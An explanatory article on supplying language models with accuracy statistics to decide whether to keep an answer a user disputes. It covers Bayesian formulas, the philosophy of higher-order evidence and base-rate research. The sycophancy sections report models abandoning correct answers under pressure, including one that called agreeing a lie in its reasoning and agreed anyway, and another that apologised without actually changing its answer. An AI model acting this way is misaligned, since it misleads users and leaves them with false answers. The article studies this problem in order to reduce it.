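# Giving a language model reliability statistics to help it decide when to hold an answer

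## What are reliability statistics, and why give them to a model?

Reliability statistics measure how often a language model, or a party who disagrees with it, has been right on some class of questions. A deployer (the company or person who makes the model available for use) can include these statistics in the model's prompt to help the model decide whether to keep an answer when a user disputes it.

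Suppose an accounting firm runs a model as an assistant on its website. A user asks whether she can deduct the cost of a home office, and the model says no. She replies that this is wrong but gives no reason. The firm's instructions to the model include the line "You answer 90% of tax questions correctly." The model can keep its answer, drop it or work through the question again, and it is not obvious how much weight it should give the 90%. The figure is an average over tax questions, and the ones that users dispute may be harder. The user may be a tax lawyer, or she may just have hoped for a different answer.

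### Terms

A model's *context* is all the text it reads before it replies. It consists of the *system prompt*, which holds the deployer's standing instructions, the conversation, and any results from tools such as a search engine. In the example, the 90% is in the system prompt and the objection is in the conversation, and the model has to judge how much weight to give each. The *adviser* is the person or second model that disputes the model's answer. The model *holds* if it then keeps its answer and *yields* if it switches to the adviser's.

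A *base rate* is how common something is in a class of cases, before anyone knows anything about the case at hand. The 90% is a base rate: the share of correct answers among all the model's answers on tax. A deployer who has tested a model in several fields can collect such rates in an *accuracy table*. This one is invented:

| Domain | Correct answers | Questions tested | Date of test |
|---|---|---|---|
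| Personal income tax | 90% | 400 | August 2026 |
| Employment law | 74% | 150 | August 2026 |
| Pension rules | 80% | 60 | February 2026 |
| Local planning rules | 55% | 20 | November 2025 |

The last two columns matter as much as the percentages. Eleven right answers out of 20 is 55%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 34% to 74%. With 360 right out of 400, the interval narrows to about 87% to 93%. The date matters because models and tax law both change.

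*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a calibrated model as one whose 90% confidence in an answer corresponds to a 90% chance that the answer is correct. An accuracy table is coarser because its tax row has one number for all tax questions, though the same model may deserve 99% confidence on a standard allowance and 50% on a cross-border pension.

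Philosophers call evidence like the 90% *higher-order evidence*. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes two uses of the term, and the one that fits here is evidence about whether one responds to evidence reliably. The tax code is evidence about whether the home office is deductible, while the 90% is evidence only about how far to trust the model's reading of the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that authors do not agree on a definition, but many of them count disagreement as a source of it, because if an equally well-informed and thoughtful person reaches another conclusion, one has some reason to suspect an error of one's own. The user's bare objection is at most evidence of this kind. If she quotes the paragraph that allows the deduction, she has added evidence on the question itself, and the model should read that paragraph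 even if its average on tax questions is good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an approach that combines higher-order evidence with calibration. In this approach, people should treat themselves like measuring instruments and match their confidence in a claim to their expected reliability. This requires information about their own reliability, which a deployed model normally lacks.

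### Why a model has no record of its own

Human forecasters who want to be calibrated write down their predictions, compare them with what happened and correct for their habitual errors. Xiao and colleagues point out that language models generally have no such history to work from. Conversations do not change a released model's parameters, and unless the deployer adds some form of memory, the model starts each conversation with no record of its earlier answers or how many were right. Introspection does not make up for this, because models appear to have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness.

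Storing the old conversations would be of limited help, because users seldom say whether an answer was right. They accept wrong answers, question right ones or say nothing. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 18 models. Each answered multiple-choice exam questions from 20 subjects in 50 sessions of 50 turns, and simulated users with uneven competence reacted to the answers. The researchers estimated each model's accuracy in each subject by counting favourable and unfavourable reactions, and the estimates were off by about 15 percentage points on average. Correcting the mistaken reactions reduced the error only to about 11 points, while giving every answer a correct label eliminated it. Missing feedback therefore caused more of the error than mistaken feedback did, and a deployer who wants an accurate table has to test the model on questions with known answers.

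### Sycophancy

The main reason to give a model these statistics is *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to side with the user at the expense of the truth. In a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues, models changed 46% of their classifications when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, cite this result as an early sign that sycophancy goes beyond matters of opinion. More recent rates vary considerably with what the user says. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while false counter-claims turned 13–27.5% of initially correct judgments into incorrect ones.

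The kind of question matters even more. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models on 200 items, with extended reasoning off and no system prompt. On items with a known answer, a scripted user then pushed a wrong answer three times. The models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about facts that a model can check in one step, and in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where a model must combine at least four clues to refute the user. Ability explains much of that gap. Models yielded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they could not solve. When the researchers reran two of the models at maximum reasoning effort, neither adopted any wrong answers on the reasoning items.

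Longer pressure gives much worse results. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who adapts each challenge to the last reply. On 100 questions with a false premise, four commercial models gave up the correct position in 25–51% of cases within five turns and in 65–97% within 25. (These rates include the 2–8% of cases in which a model did not state the correct position even at the start.)

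Whether an accuracy figure can help depends on why models yield, and the two studies suggest different reasons. Yang and colleagues describe a model that has no verified answer and follows the only party that sounds certain. Such a model lacks information, and "you answer 90% of these correctly" supplies some. Tang and colleagues looked at the written reasoning behind the concessions where they had access to it. On the false-premise questions, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of the concessions they examined from Gemini 3.1 Pro and from DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in half of those from Claude Sonnet 5. In one case DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing with the user would be a lie, then agreed anyway. A further figure would probably add little for a model in that position. The studies used different questions and very different amounts of pressure, so each account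 may hold under its own conditions. The case for reliability statistics is strongest for problems like Yang and colleagues' unsolved puzzles, where the model cannot check the claim. Where longer reasoning would settle the question, it looks like the better remedy.

Yielding is also not always a mistake, which a single rate of changed answers conceals. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared changes of answer on arithmetic problems with a known solution. Under pressure from a fairly confident user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its wrong answers far more often than its right ones, mostly after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, who tested small open models, gives a formula for the net effect. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model then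 corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it then abandons. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

so a challenge helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). On a set of exam questions, the model Qwen3-4B started at 66% correct. After the challenge it repaired 43.2% of its wrong answers and dropped 13.6% of its right ones, a gain of 5.7 points. Its break-even accuracy was about 76%. If the same two rates applied in a domain where it was right 90% of the time, the challenge would cost it about 8 points.

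An accuracy table contains the quantity *a*. This is the best argument for giving a model a table, because the same willingness to reconsider raises accuracy in domains where the model is weak and lowers it where the model is strong. But the other two rates also vary by domain. On school science questions, Qwen3-4B started at 85.9% accuracy, yet it dropped only 3.6% of its right answers when challenged and gained 3.9 points as a result of the challenge.

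Cruder remedies do not make this distinction. Lee tried a system prompt that told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and found no measurable effect, although the test allowed only very short replies. He also altered the model's internal activations. At one setting the model stopped abandoning right answers, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change.

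### How the figures reach the model

The simplest method is to put the whole accuracy table in the system prompt. The deployer writes it once, and the model receives it with every question. The model then has to find the row that applies, but a question about the tax treatment of a pension fits two rows of the table above.

A second option is to let a *router* choose the row. A router is software that labels an incoming question and sends it to one of several models or settings. The documentation of AIBrix, a system for running models on clusters of servers, describes a router that extracts the user's message, classifies its domain and selects a matching rule. The router then rewrites the request by filling in the chosen model's name, inserting a system prompt and, if the rule requires it, switching on reasoning. Labels can be broad, as in early versions of the vLLM project's router, which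 sorted questions into 14 subject categories, according to vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025).

*Router metadata* is whatever the router attaches to a question, such as its domain label and the expected accuracy. Existing software already produces most of this information. vLLM Semantic Router's *Category Configuration* describes a configuration file that can hold a score between 0 and 1 for each model in each category, which is close to an accuracy table without sample sizes or dates. *VSR Decision Tracking Headers* explains that the same router records the category it chose in a header, with values such as "math" or "business". But the router adds that header to the finished response, for the engineers who monitor the system, so the model never reads it. To turn such metadata into reliability statistics, a deployer has to copy it into the context. According to vLLM, the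 router's first major release includes a plugin that adds custom instructions to the system prompt, which a deployer could use for this. The instruction could be a tag such as "Domain: tax. Expected accuracy: 90%."

The deployer can also offer the figures through a tool, a function that the model may call while it prepares a reply. The model sends the name of a domain and gets back the accuracy, sample size and date. This keeps the context short and allows far more detailed records than a system prompt could hold, but the model receives the figures only if it calls the function.

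### Understanding, weighing and acting

If the accounting firm's model abandons its home office answer despite the 90% figure, it may have misunderstood the figure, weighed it badly against the objection, or acted wrongly on the result. Doing well at one of these separate abilities is poor evidence of doing well at another.

All 18 models in Yin and colleagues' study passed the simplest test of understanding, correctly repeating the per-subject accuracies that the researchers supplied. But understanding also requires recognising that 90% is an average and that a rate from twenty questions is imprecise. A model that can repeat a figure may still be unable to work one out. Qwen2.5-7B repeated every figure correctly but missed by about 17 points on average when it had to derive its accuracies from a list of correctly labelled results.

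Weighing means combining the figure with everything else in the context, including the model's confidence in this answer, the adviser's reliability and any reasons the adviser gives. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this with questions about the latitude of cities. After a model had chosen between two values, they told it which option another model had picked and that this other model was "known to have 70% accuracy on this latitude dataset". It is hard to decide how far a 70% adviser should move a model that was, say, 80% sure of the opposite, even though current models understand the percentage without explanation. The models were both too attached to their first answers and too sensitive to contradiction.

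A model can weigh the evidence soundly and still fail to act on the result, as the DeepSeek reply shows. It can also concede in words but keep its answer. In Lee's experiments, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as an apology, yet it gave up only about a fifth of its right answers. A user who read only the first line would have thought the model had changed its answer. A model in doubt can also do something other than hold or yield. The assistant on the firm's website could look up the rule on home offices, ask the user what she is relying on, or pass the question to an accountant. The sensible choice depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as on the 90%.

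## How should an ideal reasoner use an accuracy figure when its answer is disputed?

An accuracy figure describes how often a model is right before anyone has objected. An objection is new evidence, and how much it should change the model's confidence depends on who is objecting and how often such people object to correct answers. The usual standard is the *ideal Bayesian observer*, an imaginary reasoner who combines prior confidence and new evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Researchers can work out the observer's answer in a line or two of algebra and compare a model's behaviour with it.

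### An adviser of known accuracy

Take a question with exactly two possible answers, such as whether the accounting firm's user may deduct her home office. The model answers such questions correctly with probability *a*, and the adviser with probability *u*. Assume for the moment that their errors are independent, so that the adviser is no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong than when it is right. If the two disagree, either the model is right and the adviser wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *u*), or the model is wrong and the adviser right, which has probability (1 − *a*)*u*. The odds that the model is right are therefore

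*a*(1 − *u*) : (1 − *a*)*u*.

Suppose the adviser is right 70% of the time and the model 90%. Out of 100 questions, the model will be right and the adviser wrong on 27, and the reverse will be true on 7. The model is therefore right in 27 of their 34 disagreements, or 79%. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the two counts are 18 and 28, and it is right in 39% of disagreements.

The model should hold if *a*(1 − *u*) is greater than (1 − *a*)*u*. Multiplying out gives *a* − *au* > *u* − *au*, and the *au* terms cancel, so the model should hold exactly when *a* is greater than *u*.

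The *a* in this rule is the probability that this particular answer is right, given everything the model knows apart from the adviser's view. If the model has only the accuracy table, *a* is the figure in the relevant row. If it also has well-calibrated confidence in the answer, it should use that confidence as *a* and hold the answer when it exceeds the adviser's accuracy. If a model is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model should keep the answer but lower its confidence to 63% and tell the user that it is now less certain. The models in Kumaran and colleagues' latitude experiment did not meet this standard because they overreacted to contradiction.

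*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, a paper on how people should respond to evidence that their thinking is impaired, uses the same calculation for any instrument that has two possible readings and is equally reliable whichever possibility is true. If the instrument is right only half the time, its reading doesn't change the observer's confidence. By the same reasoning, a model's confidence should not change when a user who is right half the time objects to its answer.

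### When nobody knows the adviser's accuracy

The accounting firm rarely knows how good its users are at tax. Nor do they answer the questions independently, as the formula assumes: they read the model's answer and decide whether to object. For this situation there is a form of the calculation that does not need *u*:

odds that the answer is right after a challenge = *a*/(1 − *a*) × (rate at which users dispute right answers)/(rate at which they dispute wrong ones).

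The second factor is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is right 90% of the time, and users dispute 5% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and users dispute 45 of them, while 100 are wrong and users dispute 40. The model was right in 45 of the 85 disputed cases, so the objection lowers the probability that its answer is right from 90% to about 53%, even though the user gave no reason and may know little about tax.

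The formula with *u* is the special case of this one in which the adviser answers every two-option question independently of the model and objects whenever their answers differ. Such an adviser disputes a share 1 − *u* of the model's right answers and a share *u* of its wrong ones.

An accuracy table isn't enough to decide whether to hold a disputed answer, because it gives only the model's accuracy, *a*, and not how often users dispute right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is 90% accurate. Tax lawyers might dispute 2% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, in which case a disputed answer would have a 23% chance of being right. Customers hoping for a refund might object mainly to correct answers they dislike, disputing 30% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, and the chance would then be 95%. The model should hold its answer with the customers but not with the lawyers. A disputed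 answer from this model is equally likely to be right or wrong when users dispute wrong answers at nine times the rate of right ones.

The table below applies both calculations to the invented accuracy figures for the firm, treating every question as having two possible answers.

| Domain | Before any objection | After disagreement with a 70% adviser | After a challenge from users who dispute 5% of right and 40% of wrong answers |
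|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 90% | 79% | 53% |
| Pension rules | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| Employment law | 74% | 55% | 26% |
| Local planning rules | 55% | 34% | 13% |

The model is right more than half the time in all four domains before anyone objects, but only in income tax once these selective users have challenged its answer.

Whether a model's willingness to reconsider helps or hurts accuracy also depends on which answers users challenge. Lee measured how often Qwen3-4B, when challenged on exam questions, abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones. At those rates, challenging every answer in a domain where the model is 90% accurate would lower accuracy by about 8 points. If users challenge selectively and only 53% of the challenged answers are right, accuracy on those answers would rise by about 13 points.

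The firm could avoid estimating the two challenge rates separately by asking an accountant to check a sample of disputed answers and count how many were right. In a dispute, a system prompt with the line "when users challenged your tax answers, you were right 53% of the time" would be more useful to the model than one with the 90% figure. The 53% is still an average, and it would go out of date if the firm's users changed.

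### Shared errors, more options and unequal costs

Independent errors are a strong assumption. Two models that learned from the same outdated guide will make the same mistakes, and so will a user who has read it. Let *j* be the probability that both the model and the user are wrong on a two-option question. The probability that only the model is right is then (1 − *u*) − *j*, and the probability that only the user is right is (1 − *a*) − *j*. The difference is *a* − *u* for any value of *j*, so the more accurate party is still more likely to be right in a dispute. Shared errors increase that party's odds, because two parties who make the same mistake agree and have nothing to dispute. With accuracies of 90% for the model and 70% for the user, independence makes *j* 3%. If *j* is 8%, they disagree on 24 questions in 100 instead of 34, and the model is right on 22 of those 24, or 92%.

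When a model uses its confidence in an individual answer to decide whether to hold it, it should compare that confidence with the adviser's accuracy on similar questions, which a single overall percentage does not provide. An adviser who is right on 70% of all tax questions may be right on only 55% of those where the model is 60% sure, because the same questions are hard for both. The model should then hold its answer, even though its confidence is below the adviser's average.

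When several advisers reject a model's answer, their dissent is weaker evidence of error if they tend to think alike. Christensen makes this point in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (2016), using the example of someone who disagrees with five reliable people. If a model that is right 90% of the time answers a two-option question, and five advisers who are each right 70% of the time all reject its answer, the effect of correlation is large. The model's chance of being right drops to about 12% if the advisers are independent, but only to 79% if they always give the same answer as each other.

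With more than two options, both parties may be wrong. Suppose a question has four possible answers, all initially equally likely, and each party's errors fall evenly on the three wrong ones. The odds between the two chosen answers are the same as with two options, but the other answers now have some probability too. If a 60% model disagrees with a 70% adviser, the model has a 33% chance of being right, the adviser has a 52% chance, and there is a 15% chance that both are wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, these three chances are equal, and the model would do better to look the question up than to choose between the two answers.

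Errors are seldom spread evenly across the wrong answers, and this can reverse the decision. Suppose that whenever the 70% adviser is wrong, he gives the same answer, a popular misconception, and that he has just given it. The 60% model now has a 51% chance of being right and he has 26%, so it should keep its answer even though he is more accurate overall. If a user says only "that's wrong" and names no alternative, the probability of the model's answer may fall to 40%, but that answer can still be the most likely of the four.

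So far the aim has been to end up with the right answer as often as possible. That is the wrong aim if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the model says that a tax return is due in January and the user says October. If the model holds and is wrong, she misses the deadline. If it yields and is wrong, she files early for no reason. Let *H* be the cost of holding wrongly, *Y* the cost of yielding wrongly and *p* the chance that the model is right after the objection. Holding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H* and yielding has one of *pY*, so the model should hold only if

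*p* > *H*/(*H* + *Y*).

If missing the deadline is three times as bad as filing early, *p* has to exceed 75%. With an adviser who is right 70% of the time, the model would need to have been at least 87.5% sure before the dispute, compared with 70% when the two errors were equally bad. The threshold may well be lower for the home office question, because claiming a deduction she is not entitled to could bring a penalty, while missing a valid one costs her only the tax it would have saved.

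The same arithmetic can be used to decide whether to check the answer. If wrongly holding and wrongly yielding each cost $100, and the model has a 53% chance of being right, holding has an expected cost of $47. Any check that settles the question for less than $47 is therefore better than holding or yielding immediately. If the model has a 99% chance of being right, a check is worth at most $1.

### Should the record replace the reasoning?

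All these calculations start from the probability that the model was right before the objection, which could come from two sources. The model's record on tax questions gives 90%, while its reading of the rules on home offices might support 99% or 60%. Philosophers have debated the same choice for people, mostly through cases in which someone learns that their thinking may be impaired or that an equally good reasoner disagrees with them.

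In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White asks whether I should regard my own beliefs as an outsider would, as readings from a more or less reliable instrument. If so, it appears that I cannot reasonably trust my convictions over yours unless I already had reason to think I was more likely to be right, which is the same threshold as *a* > *u*. White argues that probabilistic considerations make this problem less serious than it looks. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz quote a rule that he suggests but does not defend. Under this rule, if I conclude that something is true, on whatever evidence, my *credence* (my degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1) should equal the reliability I expected of myself beforehand.

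White understands reliability as a propensity to be right. Past results can differ from that propensity, because a good thermometer might give bad readings through bad luck, so an accuracy table is evidence about the propensity. A reasoner who is unsure of its reliability averages the possible values, weighted by their probability. If 95% and 75% are equally likely, its expected reliability is 85%. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) extends a similar rule to cases where the evidence about one's reliability is uncertain.

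#### The case for the record

Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, discusses a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that she is at great risk of oxygen deprivation, and that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. A cocky pilot could accept the statistic and still dismiss it, reasoning that there is enough fuel, she concluded that there was, and so this must be one of the times pilots get it right. This reasoning is clearly flawed, because every pilot who had made a mistake could argue the same way.

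In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen applies to disputes a principle he calls Independence, which says that when I assess how far to trust someone who disagrees with me, I should not rely on the reasoning that led to my own belief. He gives the example of two friends with equally good past records who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Even most opponents of his general view accept that the first friend should now be hardly more confident in $43 than in $45.

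Christensen's best argument comes from logical questions. In his later paper, Alison validly derives a conclusion from two premises that nobody doubts. Ben, who has an excellent record in such puzzles, denies that the conclusion follows. If Alison may use her derivation to assess Ben, she can prove that he is wrong this time, and no record of his, however good, could count against her. Anyone who thinks that Ben's record should matter at all therefore needs a way to set the derivation aside. Exactly what to set aside is unsettled. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's wording and defends a revised principle.

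Sliwa and Horowitz argue against staying highly confident in an answer while doubting that the evidence supports it, as some philosophers would allow. In their example, Anton, an anaesthetist, works out that a patient needs dose B, then is told that he has eaten mushrooms that reduce doctors' reliability at this task to 60%. If he stayed highly confident in his answers over a long series of such patients, he would be confident that he had got nearly every dose right. Since that is far better than 60%, he would conclude that the mushrooms had not affected him, without having checked a single dose. A model that counted its own confident answers as successes would make the same mistake and conclude that its accuracy table was too pessimistic.

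#### The case for the reasoning

In Sliwa and Horowitz's example, Anton has read the evidence correctly. They add a colleague, Anna, who has the same evidence and the same warning but has misread the evidence and chosen dose A. Under the rule White describes, each should be 60% confident in the dose they chose, and both are fully rational, whichever dose the medical evidence supports. This is the best argument against letting the record replace the reasoning, because any mistake would then count as rational if the person who made it had the right level of confidence in it. The same problem arises without the mushrooms, since someone with an excellent record who misreads clear evidence for the first time in her life would also count as rational.

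Christensen answers a similar objection from Thomas Kelly. Two equally reliable people have evidence that supports a credence of 0.2. One correctly arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, and after comparing credences they both move to 0.5. In a second case the two start at 0.7 and 0.9 and settle on 0.8, even further from what the evidence supports. Kelly finds it implausible that such a compromise could make 0.8 rational, and Christensen agrees. But he replies that responding correctly to a disagreement is only one requirement for a rational credence. It does not repair an earlier misreading of the evidence, nor should a rule about disagreement be expected to.

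Isaacs (2021) argues in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* that setting confidence equal to expected reliability commits the base-rate fallacy, the error of ignoring how probable something was before the new evidence. In an example from *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, someone is 80% confident of a claim, concludes that new evidence supports it, and then learns that her reasoning was no better than chance. She should return to 80%, but setting her confidence equal to her reliability would put it at 50%. Using an accuracy table can lead to the same mistake. Suppose that only 5% of the unusual deductions users ask about are allowed, and that the model correctly judges 90% of the allowed ones and 90% of the disallowed ones. When it says that a deduction is allowed, the chance that it is right is only about 32%.

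#### Ways of combining them

Sliwa and Horowitz propose a rule that uses both kinds of evidence. One's credence in whatever the evidence *actually* favours should equal the expected reliability of one's educated guess. Anton should be 60% confident in dose B, and so should Anna, who is irrational if she is 60% confident in A. They acknowledge the objection that this rule ignores how strong the evidence is. Anton ends up at 60% whether the medical data supported dose B to a degree of 0.7 or 0.99. They reply that strong support does not protect a conclusion from doubts about the reasoner. A mathematical proof gives its conclusion the strongest possible support, yet a person who has just learned that she was drugged should still doubt a long proof.

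Schoenfield finds both rules unsatisfactory. Matching confidence to one's own judgement makes rationality too easy to achieve, as Anna's case shows. Matching it to what the evidence really supports has an odd result. Suppose a pilot misjudges the evidence, concludes that there is enough fuel and then learns that she is 60% reliable. Under this rule she should be 60% confident that there is *not* enough, and it is hard to see what in her situation would lead her to think so. For a model, Sliwa and Horowitz's rule is therefore more useful as a way to grade an answer afterwards than as an instruction, because a model that has misread the tax code cannot follow it without first discovering the mistake.

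Christensen's later paper offers something closer to a usable procedure. He argues that a single number cannot represent reliability, because people are overconfident in some conditions and underconfident in others. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.6, and then learns that wishful thinking distorts her forecasts, should raise that figure if she is planning a picnic. In his "simple thermometer model", a person sets aside the content of her reasoning and asks how likely her conclusion is, given how confident the reasoning left her and what she knows about her reliability. He also considers an idealised version that starts from the confidence her evidence would justify, which meets the objection about Anna. Christensen says a rational person must both treat herself as a thermometer and be a good one.

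*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains why the standard Bayesian observer does not settle the argument. Before take-off, a pilot does not think that the later state of her brain has any bearing on whether the fuel will last, given what the gauges show. An observer who knew what every gauge reading implied would therefore ignore the warning about oxygen. The formulas with *a* and *u* give the record some weight because they describe an observer who sees only the model's answer and has not worked through the tax code.

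A deployer could approximate Christensen's simple model by recording how often the language model's tax answers were right at different levels of confidence, such as above 95% and between 80% and 95%. If 98% of the answers in the top group were right, 98% is the figure to compare with the adviser's accuracy when the model next gives an answer with that much confidence. Because this figure comes from a record, it does not assume that the user is wrong, as the cocky pilot's argument does. Unlike a domain average, it also reflects the model's confidence in the particular answer. If a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, combining that confidence with its record is therefore better than relying on the average alone. The average is the better guide if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

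Under either approach, the model should still read a rule that the user quotes, because Independence restricts only how one assesses the other party's credibility. It is less clear whether the model may also count a second attempt at the question. Brauer notes in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular run of reasoning or a type of reasoning. If it means the particular run, the model may count a fresh calculation. But a model that misread the rule the first time may misread it again in the same way, so a second attempt from memory is much weaker evidence than looking up the text.

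## How well do language models reason with base rates?

To use an accuracy figure in a dispute, a model has to combine a base rate with new evidence. People often give the base rate too little weight, even when a problem supplies every number they need. Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*. Researchers now give language models many of the problems psychologists invented to study it.

### A medical test in percentages and in people

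Suppose 1% of the women who attend a screening clinic have a disease. The clinic's test is positive for 90% of women with the disease and 10% of women without it. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have the disease?

It is tempting to answer 90%, but that is the chance of a positive result if she is ill. The chance that she is ill, given a positive result, is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8%.

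The same problem is easier in *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. The other 990 are healthy, but 99 of them test positive. So 9 of the 108 women with a positive result are ill, or about 8%. The counts show that most positive results come from healthy women, because far more women are healthy than ill.

Kahneman and Tversky documented base-rate neglect in 1973. They gave participants short personality sketches, telling some that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both sets of participants gave nearly the same estimates of how likely the person in a sketch was to be an engineer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that many more people solve problems like the medical one when the information is given as natural frequencies. Araya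 (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, describes a study in which pupils in the fourth to sixth grades could not solve such problems with probabilities, but sixth-graders given natural frequencies did as well as adults given probabilities.

### Tests of models from 2022 to early 2025

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. The base-rate question came from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer in 10 runs and a different wrong answer in the other 90. Because this was a single question, the 100 runs show how consistently each model answered it but give little evidence of how well it reasons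 with base rates in general. The question was one of ten about beliefs, which also covered errors such as the gambler's fallacy. Newer and larger models usually did better on these ten. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two of them, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

Araya's own experiment, from February 2025, gave three models that write out their reasoning a problem from a children's colouring book. A girl has hidden a card in one of three books, and 90% of the time it is in the one next to the cat. The cat says, "It is not next to me." The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when the card is elsewhere. Out of 100 cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and the cat denies this in 18 of them. In the other 10 cases, the cat truthfully says 9 times that the card is not next to it. The card is therefore next to the cat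 in 18 of the 27 cases in which the cat says it is not.

Judging a disputed answer is the same kind of problem. If a model is right 90% of the time, and users dispute 20% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a disputed answer has the same 18 in 27 chance of being right.

| Instruction | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One right and one wrong conclusion, both from faulty reasoning | Wrong conclusion | Right |
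| Use natural frequencies | Right conclusion, faulty reasoning | Right | Right conclusion, but a wrong probability of 50% |
| Also count 100 plastic blocks | Right conclusion, faulty reasoning | Right | Right |

Gemini's first two attempts were wrong in opposite ways: one relied almost entirely on the base rate, and the other simply believed the cat. Scoring only the choice of book would have hidden most of Gemini's errors, because a model that ignores the cat still picks the right book. Each result comes from a single run, except that Gemini had two runs without advice, and the models also had to work out from coordinates which book was nearest the cat. The table is therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes these models made than of how often they made them.

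### Results for models from 2026

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. One type of problem gives the model information much like an accuracy table. In one example, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives these rates: such claims are true 30% of the time, careful sources are right in 85% of their reports and careless ones in 55%, and 65% of sources are careful. It also gives each source's record on earlier reports. The model has to use these records to judge which sources are careful, and then estimate how likely the plant is to close.

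Potash checked whether each model's answers agreed with one another as well as whether they were correct. The check uses the *law of total probability*, which says that an overall probability must equal the average of the probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. In the example, the chance that one of the newspapers is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must then be

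0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 30.7%.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. When a problem of this type, or a similar one about diagnosing faults, stated every rate as a number, all seven models gave almost exactly the right answer. Six of the models were tested on only five such problems of each type, but the results show little sign of base-rate neglect when every rate is stated.

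The models did much worse when the prompt replaced numbers with phrases such as "most sources are careful". Potash measured errors in log-odds, a scale on which a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. Averaged over the models, the error was 0.09 with numbers and 0.69 with words, though these averages also include harder problems that combine several claims. Around a true probability of 50%, these errors equal roughly 2 and 17 percentage points. Part of the larger error comes from how models interpret the words, since a model may take "usually" to mean 70% where Potash meant 85%. Each model's answers also disagreed with each other more on the verbal problems, which this difference in interpretation does not explain. Over all the problems of this kind, the direct and the reconstructed answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for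 Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, the gap equaled about 9 points around 50%.

In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) applied the same law to estimates about populations. They repeatedly split a population into smaller groups, asked models about each group, and combined the answers into an estimate for the whole. With current frontier models, the combined estimates often contradicted the models' direct estimates. They also found that the combined estimates were often closer to human reference data, so the models had relevant information about the groups that their direct estimates did not reflect.

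Potash found no such general advantage. The reconstructed answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39–49% of cases, depending on the model. The results may differ because Potash's prompts contained all the evidence, while Wolf and colleagues' models had to supply their own information about each group, and a question about a specific group may bring out information that a general question does not. An accuracy table resembles Potash's prompts in that the deployer supplies the figures.

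### Why models get base-rate problems wrong

A language model can get a base-rate problem wrong because it makes an arithmetic error, overlooks the base rate, or avoids applying the base rate to people. These causes need different remedies, and accuracy alone doesn't show which one produced the error.

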